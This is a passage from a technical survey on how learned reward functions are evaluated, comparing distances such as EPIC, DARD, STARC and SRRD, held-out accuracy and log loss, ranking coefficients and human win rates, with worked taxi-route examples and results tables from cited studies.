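|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

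EPIC clearly separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, including in the maze with the moved wall. It is of little use for judging smaller differences. The reward learned from comparisons was about twice as far from the true one as the reward fitted to labels, but policies trained on it got a higher return in the second maze. Their return there was also higher than that of policies trained on the true reward, so part of the variation comes from policy training.

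The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, far better than new policies trained on the same rewards. McKinney and colleagues' relearning failures follow the same pattern. In the AIRL case, the EPIC distance would have been a warning sign.

Mirage's measured distance depends heavily on coverage. An agent moving at random rarely reaches the remote spot, so with random coverage Mirage has a lower distance than any learned reward. Mixing random moves with an expert's moves covers more of the maze and raises Mirage's distance to 0.397. Measures based on sampled transitions can't detect errors in places missing from the sample.

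Gleave and colleagues also compared EPIC with two alternatives on a simpler task. One correlates the total rewards of episodes, and the other searches for the closest equivalent reward. For a pair of equivalent rewards, the alternatives gave distances of 0.56 and 0.58, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. The search took 31 hours to compare all the rewards in the task, and a low-precision version of EPIC took 17 seconds.

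### Transitions that can't happen

Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it needs rewards for impossible events, such as a taxi that jumps across the country in one step. A hand-written reward function may give a sensible value for such a jump, but a neural network trained on real journeys can output almost anything because its training data contained no similar examples.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) as a repair. It needs a transition model T, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The canonical reward becomes

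$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m_T(s') - m_T(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(S',A,S'')\right]$$

m_T(s) is again the average reward for leaving s, but only over next states that the model predicts. In the last term, S′ is a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC. The last term can still involve impossible moves, because S″ follows from s′ and not from S′, but the two states are usually close together.

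Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and on Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for a target. The "noisy" reward in the table is a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. The distances are for random coverage, and higher returns are better.

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
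|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noisy | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Reward labels | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order, while DARD ranks them correctly. Impossible transitions seem to cause EPIC's error. When Wulfe and colleagues added shuffled, mostly impossible transitions to the label-based model's training data, the model's EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls fell from 0.690 to 0.014.

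The returns in Bouncing Balls are weaker evidence that DARD predicts behaviour. The true reward, which has a distance of zero, produced the lowest return, probably because the shaped rewards were easier to learn from. In Reacher, a gap of only 0.014 in DARD separates a good policy from a poor one, so the size of the distance is little help in predicting the size of the loss.

DARD also fails where neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward. Subtracting local averages then removes most of the signal and leaves the noise. In PointMaze, the DARD distance between a well-fitted reward and the true one was 0.195, compared with 0.015 for EPIC. Making each time step five times as long, so that neighbouring rewards differed more, reduced the DARD distance to 0.016.

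The repair also requires someone to supply or learn the transition model, and the distance is only valid while the environment behaves as the model predicts. EPIC doesn't rely on a transition model, which is an advantage if the company may later move to a town with different roads. The repair's computation also grows with the square of the number of sampled actions. Wulfe and colleagues used 8 values for each of two dimensions in Bouncing Balls, or 64 actions. With 8 values for each joint, an arm with seven joints would have about two million actions, so a researcher would have to sample them more sparsely.

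### Soundness and completeness

*STARC* (2023) raises the deeper objection that EPIC's theorem bounds the wrong kind of regret. The bound is relative to the size of the reward function, but much of that size can come from things the agent can't influence.

Suppose the taxi chooses the back road or the motorway on each trip and then meets a green or red light with equal probability on either road. The passenger's reward is 1 for green and −1 for red, plus 0.1 for the back road or minus 0.1 for the motorway. One learned reward swaps only the two road values, and another swaps only the two light values.

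| Learned reward | EPIC distance | Share of achievable reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Roads swapped | 0.10 | 100% |
| Lights swapped | 0.995 | 0% |

The first reward makes the taxi take the worse road every time, even though it is close to the true reward by EPIC distance. The second leads to perfect behaviour despite being almost opposite to the true reward by the same measure. DARD gives the same two distances. Shrinking the road term from 0.1 to 0.01 would reduce the first EPIC distance to 0.01 without changing the taxi's choices. EPIC's bound still holds because the loss is small compared with the rewards for lights.

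*STARC* instead measures regret against the range between the best and worst policies. Write J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected total reward under R₁ and R₂. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1,R_2)$$

It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies that R₂ ranks this way satisfies

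$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2) \;\ge\; L\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1,R_2)$$

Completeness also requires d to be zero when all policies have equal value under each reward. Soundness ensures that a small d guarantees low regret, and completeness ensures the converse.

The paper proves that EPIC isn't sound in any environment. It isn't complete either, since some pairs of rewards rank all policies the same way in every environment and still have a positive EPIC distance. DARD is incomplete in some environments because impossible transitions can still affect its last term. Wulfe and colleagues also did not prove a regret bound for DARD.

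Whether the range is the right yardstick depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the traffic-light example, the passenger may barely notice which road the taxi takes, so a company that wants to know how unhappy she will be could reasonably ignore the error. But the error matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the learner captured the part of her preferences that it can act on, because it got that part completely wrong.

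STARC metrics (the name is short for standardised reward comparison) follow a three-step recipe:

1. Canonicalise each reward, removing potential shaping and any differences between possible next states that average out.
2. Normalise it, dividing by a norm such as L2 so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, for example with L2 again.

One way to do the first step is to fix any policy π, find its value function V (the expected future reward from each state) and calculate

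$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim T(s,a)}\left[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\right]$$

This is how much the agent gains by taking action a once before going back to π. In the example, if π picks a road by coin toss, the effect of the lights averages out, leaving a gain of 0.1 for the back road and −0.1 for the motorway. The reward with swapped roads is then the exact opposite of the true reward, and the reward with swapped lights is identical to it.

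Every STARC metric is sound and complete, and its value is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Any two distances with both properties stay within constant factors of each other. The proofs cover finite sets of states and actions. They don't show that U and L are close, so a given distance may still correspond to a wide range of losses.

A policy's expected reward is the dot product of the reward function with a vector of how often the policy makes each transition. The reward function therefore corresponds to the weight vector w, and the transition frequencies correspond to φ. A STARC metric behaves like the angle between two reward functions after removing the directions in which no two policies' frequency vectors differ.

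*STARC* tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric that used L2 in both later steps. Squaring these correlations shows that the distances account for 61%, 61% and 73% of the variation in regret. Using L1 instead raised the STARC metric's correlation to 0.873, while one pair of norms cut the correlation for EPIC's canonical rewards to 0.052.

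In larger environments, the distance must be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be poor. In Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the exact distance is 0. The estimated distance between the true reward and its opposite was 1.71, although the exact distance is 2. The estimates still ranked the five rewards in the expected order, but they were too inaccurate to measure how close each one was to the true reward.

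### Too few transitions

Sampling also affects the older distances. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10×10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. The usual approximation of EPIC adds up the available rewards and divides by the number there would be with full coverage, so its averages are wrong when many transitions are missing.

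One experiment used 1,000 randomly shaped versions of the same reward, which should all have the same canonical value. The standard deviation of that value was 0 with every transition available, 2.84 with about a third missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

Nyanhongo and colleagues propose the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which adds further averages over transitions that the sample is likely to contain. They prove that if the sample includes nearly all the transitions that follow the environment's normal course, the largest error that shaping leaves in SRRD, relative to the size of the rewards, is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

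They then used each distance to identify the agent behind a reward function by finding the most similar functions whose agents were known. The 28 tests covered seven settings, including the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 tests and than DARD in 24. The reported accuracies average 73.6% for SRRD, 70.0% for DARD, 69.9% for EPIC and 67.3% for a Pearson distance without canonicalisation. SRRD's gains are consistent but modest, and identifying an agent is a different task from predicting regret.

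Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC metrics out of these tests, arguing that calculating a value function can take about as much computation as learning a policy, which direct comparison was meant to avoid. *STARC* had already argued that the value function of any fixed policy will do, and that a neural network can approximate it wherever reinforcement learning is practical. The two papers' experiments don't settle which distance is better for a large problem with sparse data.

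### Rewards for language models

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these distances for offline evaluation when a dataset contains true rewards, because they don't require training a policy. The main experiments on these distances used games, robotics and small artificial worlds. Nyanhongo and colleagues leave language models to future work and suggest separate distances for criteria such as bias, safety and reasoning.

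The theory carries over fairly simply if we treat a prompt as the state and a whole answer as the action, after which the task ends. Shaping can then only add the same constant to the scores of all answers to a given prompt, and Bradley–Terry training leaves that same constant undetermined. Canonicalising means subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers.

Suppose one reward model gives two answers to a physics prompt scores of 1 and 2, and two answers to a cooking prompt scores of 6 and 7. Another model gives the same physics answers 2 and 1, and the same cooking answers 7 and 6. The raw scores have a correlation of 0.92 and a Pearson distance of 0.20, because both models score the cooking answers higher. Subtracting each prompt's average score changes the correlation to −1 and the distance to 1, because the models rank the two answers to each prompt in opposite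 order.

Applying EPIC's formula literally would be a mistake here. It draws actions independently of states, so it would compare the reward functions on prompts paired with unrelated answers, such as a physics question and a recipe. This is another form of Wulfe and colleagues' objection. Drawing several answers to each prompt from the language model avoids the problem, but the resulting distance covers only answers that the model already tends to give.

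When there is no true reward to compare with, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other and trusting the largest cluster, since several methods arrived at it independently. This works less well if all the methods learned from the same people's answers, because the learned rewards may share the same mistakes.

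## Agreement on rankings and held-out choices

When nobody knows the true reward, a researcher can still test a learned one on answers that she kept out of the fit. The simplest score is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the option the person chose has the higher learned reward. Like the cosine, accuracy doesn't depend on the length of ŵ. Log-likelihood does, because it also counts how much probability the model gave to each choice. Researchers often report it as log loss, the average over N held-out choices with the sign reversed:

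$$\text{log loss} = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(\text{option chosen in pair } i)$$

Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores ln 2, or 0.693.

### Equal accuracy, unequal log loss

Estimate A, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the vector (6, 3, 1), which is ten times as long, give the higher reward to the same route in every pair. Suppose the taxi passenger makes five choices, and in the second she chooses the back road over the motorway. For each choice, the table shows A's reward for the route she chose minus its reward for the other route, and the probability of her choice under each vector in the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.

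| Choice | Lead under A | Probability from A | Probability from ten times A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.769 | >0.999 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.668 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.993 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.953 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 80% |
| Log loss | | 0.534 | 1.013 |

The longer vector does worse than a coin toss because it gave the fifth choice a probability of only 0.7%. A more consistent passenger would seldom make a choice that the vector rated so unlikely, and the longer vector might score better for her.

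Even the true weights have a positive log loss when people choose noisily. They give the back road a 62% chance, so their expected log loss on that pair is 0.663. A's is 0.667 and the longer vector's is 2.64. Each vector's excess over the true weights' expected loss is the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. KL has its usual meaning here because the model treats the passenger's choice as random.

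A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that when it gives a route a 70% chance, the passenger takes that route about 70% of the time. To check this, a researcher groups the predictions by probability and compares each group's average probability with its share of correct predictions. In the five choices, A gives its preferred route an average probability of 65%, and the longer vector gives it 99%. Both are right 80% of the time, so A looks underconfident and the longer vector overconfident, though a real test needs far more than five choices.

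Multiplying ŵ by a constant can correct such errors without changing which route scores higher. Multiplying A by 2.4 gives the lowest log loss on these choices, 0.470. In practice, the researcher should fit the constant on answers outside the test set. Good calibration alone doesn't show that a model can predict choices. If the order of the two routes is random, a model that gives every route 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless for prediction. Pooling users can also hide errors, because a model may be overconfident about careless choosers and underconfident about careful ones.

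### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

A person can also rank several outcomes, which gives an answer for every pair of them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such rankings to score a reward function. Unlike EPIC, their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient doesn't require a true reward. The person ranks trajectories, or gambles over trajectories, and the reward function ranks the same items by expected total reward. The coefficient is Kendall's τ-b, the version of τ that corrects for ties:

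$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's.

In their example, a car earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9×10 − 0.1×50 = 4. Most people would presumably rather stay parked than take it.

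| Pair | Person prefers | Reward function prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe drive or parked | Safe drive | Safe drive (10 to 0) |
| Safe drive or gamble | Safe drive | Safe drive (10 to 4) |
| Safe drive or crash | Safe drive | Safe drive (10 to −50) |
| Parked or gamble | Parked | Gamble (4 to 0) |
| Parked or crash | Parked | Parked (0 to −50) |
| Gamble or crash | Gamble | Gamble (4 to −50) |

Five pairs agree and one doesn't, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. If the person had called the gamble and staying parked equally good, Y₀ would be 1 and the coefficient would be 5/√(5×6) = 0.91.

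The coefficient reflects how many reversals there are but not how much each one matters. Any crash penalty between 0 and 90 gives 0.67, and any penalty above 90 gives 1. A reward of 11 for staying parked, with the other rewards unchanged, also gives 0.67, because it corrects the ranking of the gamble but puts parking above the safe drive. The original reward function still ranks the safe drive highest, while this one ranks staying parked highest.

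Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying the rewards by a positive constant never changes the coefficient. For tasks without an end, potential shaping is also guaranteed to leave it unchanged, but only if the two items in each pair start from the same distribution of states. In the earlier shaping example, the starting states differ. Driving from town to the airport and staying there is worth 2, and so is starting at the airport and staying. After shaping, the first is still worth 2 but the second is worth −2, so the tie becomes a strict preference for the first.

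Coverage matters here as it does for EPIC, so Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied behaviour from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In their test task, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200.

They then tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward functions. Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners worked on Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world in which an agent must eat as often as possible but can't eat while thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between two reward functions at a time. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on the chosen function did better at the task than agents trained on the other.

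| Information about the two reward functions | Successful choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The functions alone | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Both improvements were statistically significant. Average times were 40% to 49% shorter with the coefficient, but those differences weren't significant and don't include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

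The "expert" was the task's own score, the number of steps without hunger. The same score determined which choices were successful, and participants could just pick the function with the higher coefficient. The study is therefore good evidence that the coefficient is easy to use when the ranking is right, but it provides no evidence about rankings from real experts, who may be inconsistent or unsure.

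### Why accurate predictions don't imply recovered weights

Many pairs are so easy that almost any sensible weights predict the choice correctly. Under the assumptions of the θ/π formula, splitting the pairs at the median gap in true reward gives an easy half and a hard half.

| Estimate | All pairs | Easy half | Hard half |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.7% | >99.9% | 87.5% |
| B | 92.7% | >99.9% | 85.4% |
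| U | 88.6% | 99.4% | 77.8% |

Even the uniform guess U is almost perfect on the easy half, so a test set of such pairs would make every method look excellent.

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on a few human answers and many answers from a teacher model, and adjusts during training how strongly the human answers correct the teacher's. Its simulation has 20 true weights, 50 noisy "human" answers and 5,000 teacher answers. The experiment sets the teacher's weight error as an input, by adding a vector of length μ to the true weights w*. Training minimises log loss, and the reported result is accuracy on 10,000 noiseless held-out pairs.

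The features are Gaussian, so the θ/π formula converts the teacher's weight error into accuracy. The true vector has a length of about 4.5, so even the worst teacher, with μ = 1, is only about 13° from it and mislabels about 7% of pairs. The angle between B and the passenger's weights is about the same. For μ up to 0.4, ABC-Align nearly matched training on the teacher's answers alone and beat the other methods. Its gains were mostly on hard pairs, as expected, because the easy half leaves so little room for improvement.

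The real preference data had no true weights to compare against, so Frankel and colleagues relied on accuracy. With human labels for 1% of the training pairs and a teacher that was wrong 20% of the time, ABC-Align reached 77%, compared with 70% for the next-best method and 64% for human labels alone. Another test used 5% human labels and a randomly initialised teacher that agreed with people half the time. ABC-Align still scored 71%, compared with 66% without the teacher. A teacher at chance level should provide little information about preferences, so some of the method's advantage may come from a side effect such as regularisation, which accuracy can't distinguish from better use of the teacher's answers.

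Noise in the held-out answers narrows the gaps between methods. If 20% of answers are reversed at random, A's expected accuracy falls from 93.7% to 76.2% and U's from 88.6% to 73.2%. With 500 test answers, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the three-point gap would be hard to detect. For the same share of reversed answers, Bradley–Terry noise narrows the gaps more because it falls mostly on close pairs, which separate good weights from mediocre ones. It also limits the accuracy of every method, even one that recovers the exact weights.

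Correlated features cause a different failure, which more data can't fix. If every extra point of speed in one town comes with an extra point of comfort, only the sum of the speed and comfort weights affects the probabilities there. That sum is 0.5 for both the passenger's weights, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the vector (0.5, −1, 1.5), so the two give every pair the same probability and have identical accuracy, log loss and calibration. But their cosine is only 0.22, and the second vector gives speed a negative weight.

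The error becomes visible when the company moves to a town where speed and comfort no longer vary together. Suppose one route is as safe as another, two points faster and one point less comfortable. The passenger's true weights score it 0.4 higher than the other route, but the learned weights score it 3.5 lower. Held-out answers usually come from the same collection as the training answers, so they can't reveal this error. The company would have to test on choices from the new town.

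### When people don't choose as the model assumes

Held-out tests also treat the person's answers as correct, even when she was unable to decide. Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when such a person has to answer anyway. She chooses among candidates with five features, each scored from 0 to 1. She is indifferent if the weighted feature differences, ignoring their signs, add up to less than 0.25. She is conflicted if the pros and cons nearly cancel, leaving less than a quarter of the sum of those differences. The taxi passenger would be conflicted about the back road and the motorway, because her weighted differences add up to 0.29 on a 0–1 scale, but only 0.05 remains after they cancel.

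The learner assumed Bradley–Terry choices throughout. When the simulated person did choose that way, the error in the learned weights was negligible. Flanigan and Si then tried three other ways for the simulated person to choose when undecided: tossing a coin, following the most important feature that favoured one option clearly enough, or picking the candidate most like themselves. They ran each version with 40 true vectors.

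| How she settles indecision | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The figures are shares of the available range of reward. The wrong assumption about how she answers caused a large error by L1 distance, as the learner put 14% to 24% of the total weight on the wrong features, but average regret stayed low.

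The cosine closely tracked average regret, because typical decisions depended on whether the learned vector still pointed in roughly the right direction. Following the most important feature made the learner exaggerate a weight that was already large. It gave that feature too much weight in 38 of the 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. Favouring similar candidates instead pulled the weights towards the person's own features, which could be a very different direction. Coin tosses didn't push the weights in any consistent direction, and they caused the least average regret but more worst-case regret than following the top feature.

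A held-out test could miss the bias towards similar candidates, because the test answers would have the same bias and a model that reproduced it would score higher on it. One remedy is to let people say that they can't decide. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used such reports reduced the L1 error to 0.014 after 100 questions. The error was 0.16 for a learner that received forced answers with exactly the noise it assumed, and 0.34 for one that discarded undecided answers. These learners chose their own questions, and the simulated person reported her indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the option to avoid the effort of deciding.

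### Choosing questions to improve a particular measure

If a researcher knows which measure matters, she can choose the training questions to improve it. The standard approach picks the question with the highest expected information gain, the one that most reduces uncertainty about all the weights. Some of that uncertainty may have no effect on behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* instead picks the question Q that maximises

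$$\sum_{q}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\left[P(q\mid Q,w)\,P(q\mid Q,w')\,f(w,w')\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[P(q\mid Q,w)\right]}$$

where q runs over the possible answers, w and w′ are independent draws from the learner's current belief, and f scores how alike two reward functions are. The formula gives the expected similarity of two candidates that remain plausible after the answer.

Suppose the company has four equally likely candidates for a passenger's preferences. She puts either safety or speed first, and she cares either a lot or a little about comfort. In the new town, all routes are equally comfortable, and safety-first and speed-first candidates agree on half the choices. Two candidates drawn independently at random therefore agree on 75% of choices on average. A question that settles how much she cares about comfort and one that settles whether she puts safety or speed first would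 each halve the number of candidates. The first would leave average agreement at 75%, while the second would raise it to 100%. Both questions have the same information gain, but the new rule picks the second.

The paper tries three versions of f. The first is the log-likelihood of one reward function's choices under the other, and the second is EPIC distance with its sign reversed. The third, based on a method called ρ-projection, converts each function's rewards for a fixed set of trajectories into probabilities and measures the L2 distance between them. In all three tasks, simulated users answered questions in one setting and the learned reward had to work in another:

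- In a synthetic task, the reward was a weighted sum of 15 features, and ten of the features had a different distribution in the second setting.
- In a simulated feeding task, the learner asked about one model of robot arm to find out where a patient wanted the spoon, then applied the answer to another model.
- In a text task, it learned weights for writing quality from comments on a Reddit forum about veterinary questions, then scored comments on a philosophy forum.

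The new rule beat information gain in every task, by up to 85%. The paper used EPIC only in the feeding task because the other two have no state-by-state transitions. In the synthetic task, each version did best on the measure it was built to improve, but in the text task the log-likelihood version eventually did best on both measures. The paper suggests this may be because the method picks one question at a time, without planning ahead.

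Part of the new rule's advantage comes from extra information, because it used sample options from the second setting to calculate f, while information gain took no account of that setting. Every task involved a change of setting, so the experiments don't show how much the rule would help a company that learns and uses the weights in the same town.

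## What a human win rate measures, and its strengths

A company that doesn't know its passengers' true weights can still offer them two rides and ask which they prefer. The human win rate is the share of such comparisons in which people prefer a system's output to a baseline's. The learned weights affect the win rate only by changing the system's output.

### Baselines, ties and judges

The baseline can be a rival system, an older version, or the same model without personalisation. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) uses the response that a generative model gives before it learns anything about the user, with output randomness set to zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward for a given user and prompt also has the highest win rate, whatever the baseline.

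Averaging over prompts breaks this rule. Suppose system X offers a passenger routes worth 3 points on one trip and 0 on another, while system Y offers routes worth 1.2 on both. Against a baseline worth 0 on both trips, with β = 1, X wins 73% of comparisons and Y wins 77%. Against a better baseline, worth 2 on both trips, X wins 43% and Y wins 31%. The ranking of two systems can therefore depend on which baseline the researcher picks.

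How ties are counted can also change a ranking. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two questions a US Supreme Court justice would more realistically ask a lawyer at a given point in a hearing. Some questions came from language models and others from the real transcripts. Participants could also call a tie or mark both questions as bad. The reported win rate gives half a point for a tie and nothing to either side when both are bad. The last two columns show the win rate under other rules.

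| Source of questions | Wins | Losses | Ties | Both bad | Reported win rate | Without "both bad" | Wins and losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 62 | 46 | 31 | 13 | 51.0% | 55.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 62 | 41 | 26 | 23 | 49.3% | 58.1% | 60.2% |
| Real justices | 46 | 55 | 33 | 18 | 41.1% | 46.6% | 45.5% |

GPT-4o is ahead of Gemini under the reported rule but behind it under the other two. The break-even point under the reported rule also isn't 50%, because both sides' scores fall when both questions in a pair are bad.

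The real justices' low score also depends on what the human judges look for. Zhang and colleagues explain that justices sometimes make neutral remarks about procedure, while the models always probe the argument, which the judges may find more interesting. They warn against concluding that the models outperform real justices.

Those judges were outside raters who saw the facts of the case and the preceding conversation. They assessed realism, not whether a question suited them personally. Only the passenger can say whether a taxi ride strikes the balance she wants, though an outside rater can say whether it looks safe. She can judge only what the company shows her. If she sees two routes on a map, with no sign of how bumpy they are, her weight on comfort can't affect her answer.

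### From reward differences to win rates

A win rate estimates the chance that a judge prefers the system's output, averaged over prompts and judges. Let φ̂ be the features of the system's output for prompt x and φ̃ those of the baseline's. If judge j has weights w_j and consistency β_j, and ties are impossible, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x,j}\left[\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta_j\, w_j\cdot(\hat\varphi_x-\tilde\varphi_x)\right)}\right]$$

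For a single judge and prompt, with β = 1, the reward difference determines the win rate:

| Reward difference | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 27% | 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The first point of extra reward adds 23 percentage points to the win rate, but the third adds only 7. When the win rate is already near 100%, further improvement therefore changes it little, and a harder baseline would show that improvement better.

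The formula ln(p/(1−p)) converts a win rate p into a reward difference multiplied by β. This works for one judge and one prompt, but not for a win rate averaged over judges or prompts. If half the judges see a difference of 2 and the other half see −1, the win rate is 57%, which converts to 0.30. The true average difference is 0.5.

Even perfect weights don't guarantee a high win rate. A system with the taxi passenger's exact weights takes the back road. If the baseline takes the motorway, she prefers the system's choice only 62% of the time at β = 1.

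Identical outputs also pull the win rate towards 50% when ties count as half. If two systems choose different routes on only a fifth of trips, and passengers prefer the first system's route on 80% of those, its win rate over all trips is 56%. If researchers report how often the outputs differ, readers can tell a rare large improvement from a frequent small one.

### How many comparisons are enough?

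The standard error of a win rate p over n independent comparisons is √(p(1−p)/n). For 60 wins in 100 comparisons, it is 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 50% to 70%, so the system might be much better than the baseline or barely different from it.

Small advantages need large studies. To have an 80% chance of telling a true win rate of 55% from 50%, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs

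$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.55\times0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

That number is right only if the comparisons are independent, and repeated answers from one person aren't. A passenger who dislikes fast driving will keep choosing the slower system. If each judge makes m comparisons, and two answers from the same judge have a correlation of r, the variance of the win rate is 1 + (m−1)r times as large. Ten judges who make ten comparisons each, with r = 0.2, supply about as much information as 36 independent comparisons, which widens the interval around 60% to 44–76%. Asking the same ten people more questions can never provide more information than 50 independent comparisons would, but recruiting more people can.

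The same applies to prompts. A thousand people comparing the same two rides provide precise evidence about those rides but little about others.

### The human study in *Promptable Behaviors*

Hwang and colleagues used human judges to test the weights they had inferred for their household robot. They wrote five scenarios: an urgent search before a meeting, a search on a limited battery, a tour of a new home, a search after someone has rearranged the house, and a quiet search at midnight. The robot produced a trajectory for every scenario with each inference method.

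Participants read a scenario and chose between the trajectory made for it and one made for a different scenario. With K scenarios, the win rate is

$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j\ne i} H(i,\tau_i,\tau_j)$$

where H is 1 if the participant prefers trajectory τ_i for scenario i and 0 otherwise. Five scenarios give 20 such comparisons, and guessing would score 50%. The table sets the results beside the cosines between the inferred weights and the experts' weights.

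| Input | Number of inputs | Win rate | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between groups of two | 25 | 65.0% | 0.935 |
| Instruction, ChatGPT with reasoning | 1 | 60.0% | 0.614 |
| Choices between groups of five | 10 | 58.8% | 0.862 |
| Demonstration | 1 | 55.6% | 0.707 |
| Choices between two trajectories | 50 | 55.2% | 0.358 |

The paper describes the best method as up to 17.8% better than the others. That figure is relative, and the top and bottom rows differ by 9.8 percentage points.

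The study tests behaviour as well as comparing weights. The two measures agree on the best and worst methods but disagree about ChatGPT, which comes fourth by cosine and second by win rate. Perhaps its errors in the weights made little difference to how the robot moved. Chance could also explain the disagreement if few people took part. Even distinguishing a win rate of 65.0% from one of 55.2% with 80% power takes about 390 independent judgments per method, or about 20 people who each judge all 20 pairs once. It takes more people if each person's answers are correlated.

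The win rates have no outside baseline, because each trajectory is compared only with others from the same method. A robot that moved clumsily in every scenario could still score well if it was quieter at midnight and faster before the meeting. A perfect method might also score below 100%. If the urgent and low-battery scenarios called for the same weights as each other, and the new-home and rearranged-home scenarios did too, four of the 20 comparisons would be decided by chance, and perfect weights would score at most 90% on average.

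The participants judged how well a trajectory fitted a written scenario, so the study, like the expert weights, doesn't show whether the robot can learn what a particular person wants.

### When judges test their own preferences

Pădurean and colleagues ran a larger study in which half the participants judged by their own preferences. Their method, UserAlign, picks a response for a user from a fixed pool. It describes each response by features from a pretrained model, 64 for text and 512 for images, and keeps a set of weight vectors consistent with the user's answers so far. Each question pairs the response that currently looks best with the one that might beat it by the largest margin. UserAlign can rule out weights quickly because it treats every answer as free of error.

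The researchers recruited 960 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person received one request, either for food advice, with a pool of 20 answers, or for an image, with a pool of 40. Half acted as a described persona, and the rest followed their own taste. After answering 10 questions about food or 20 about images, participants compared the selected response with the unpersonalised baseline, without knowing which method had selected it. They also compared the baseline with a response drawn at random from the pool. A rival method, IIDBest, learned weights from randomly chosen questions.

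| Whose preferences, and task | Random response | IIDBest | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
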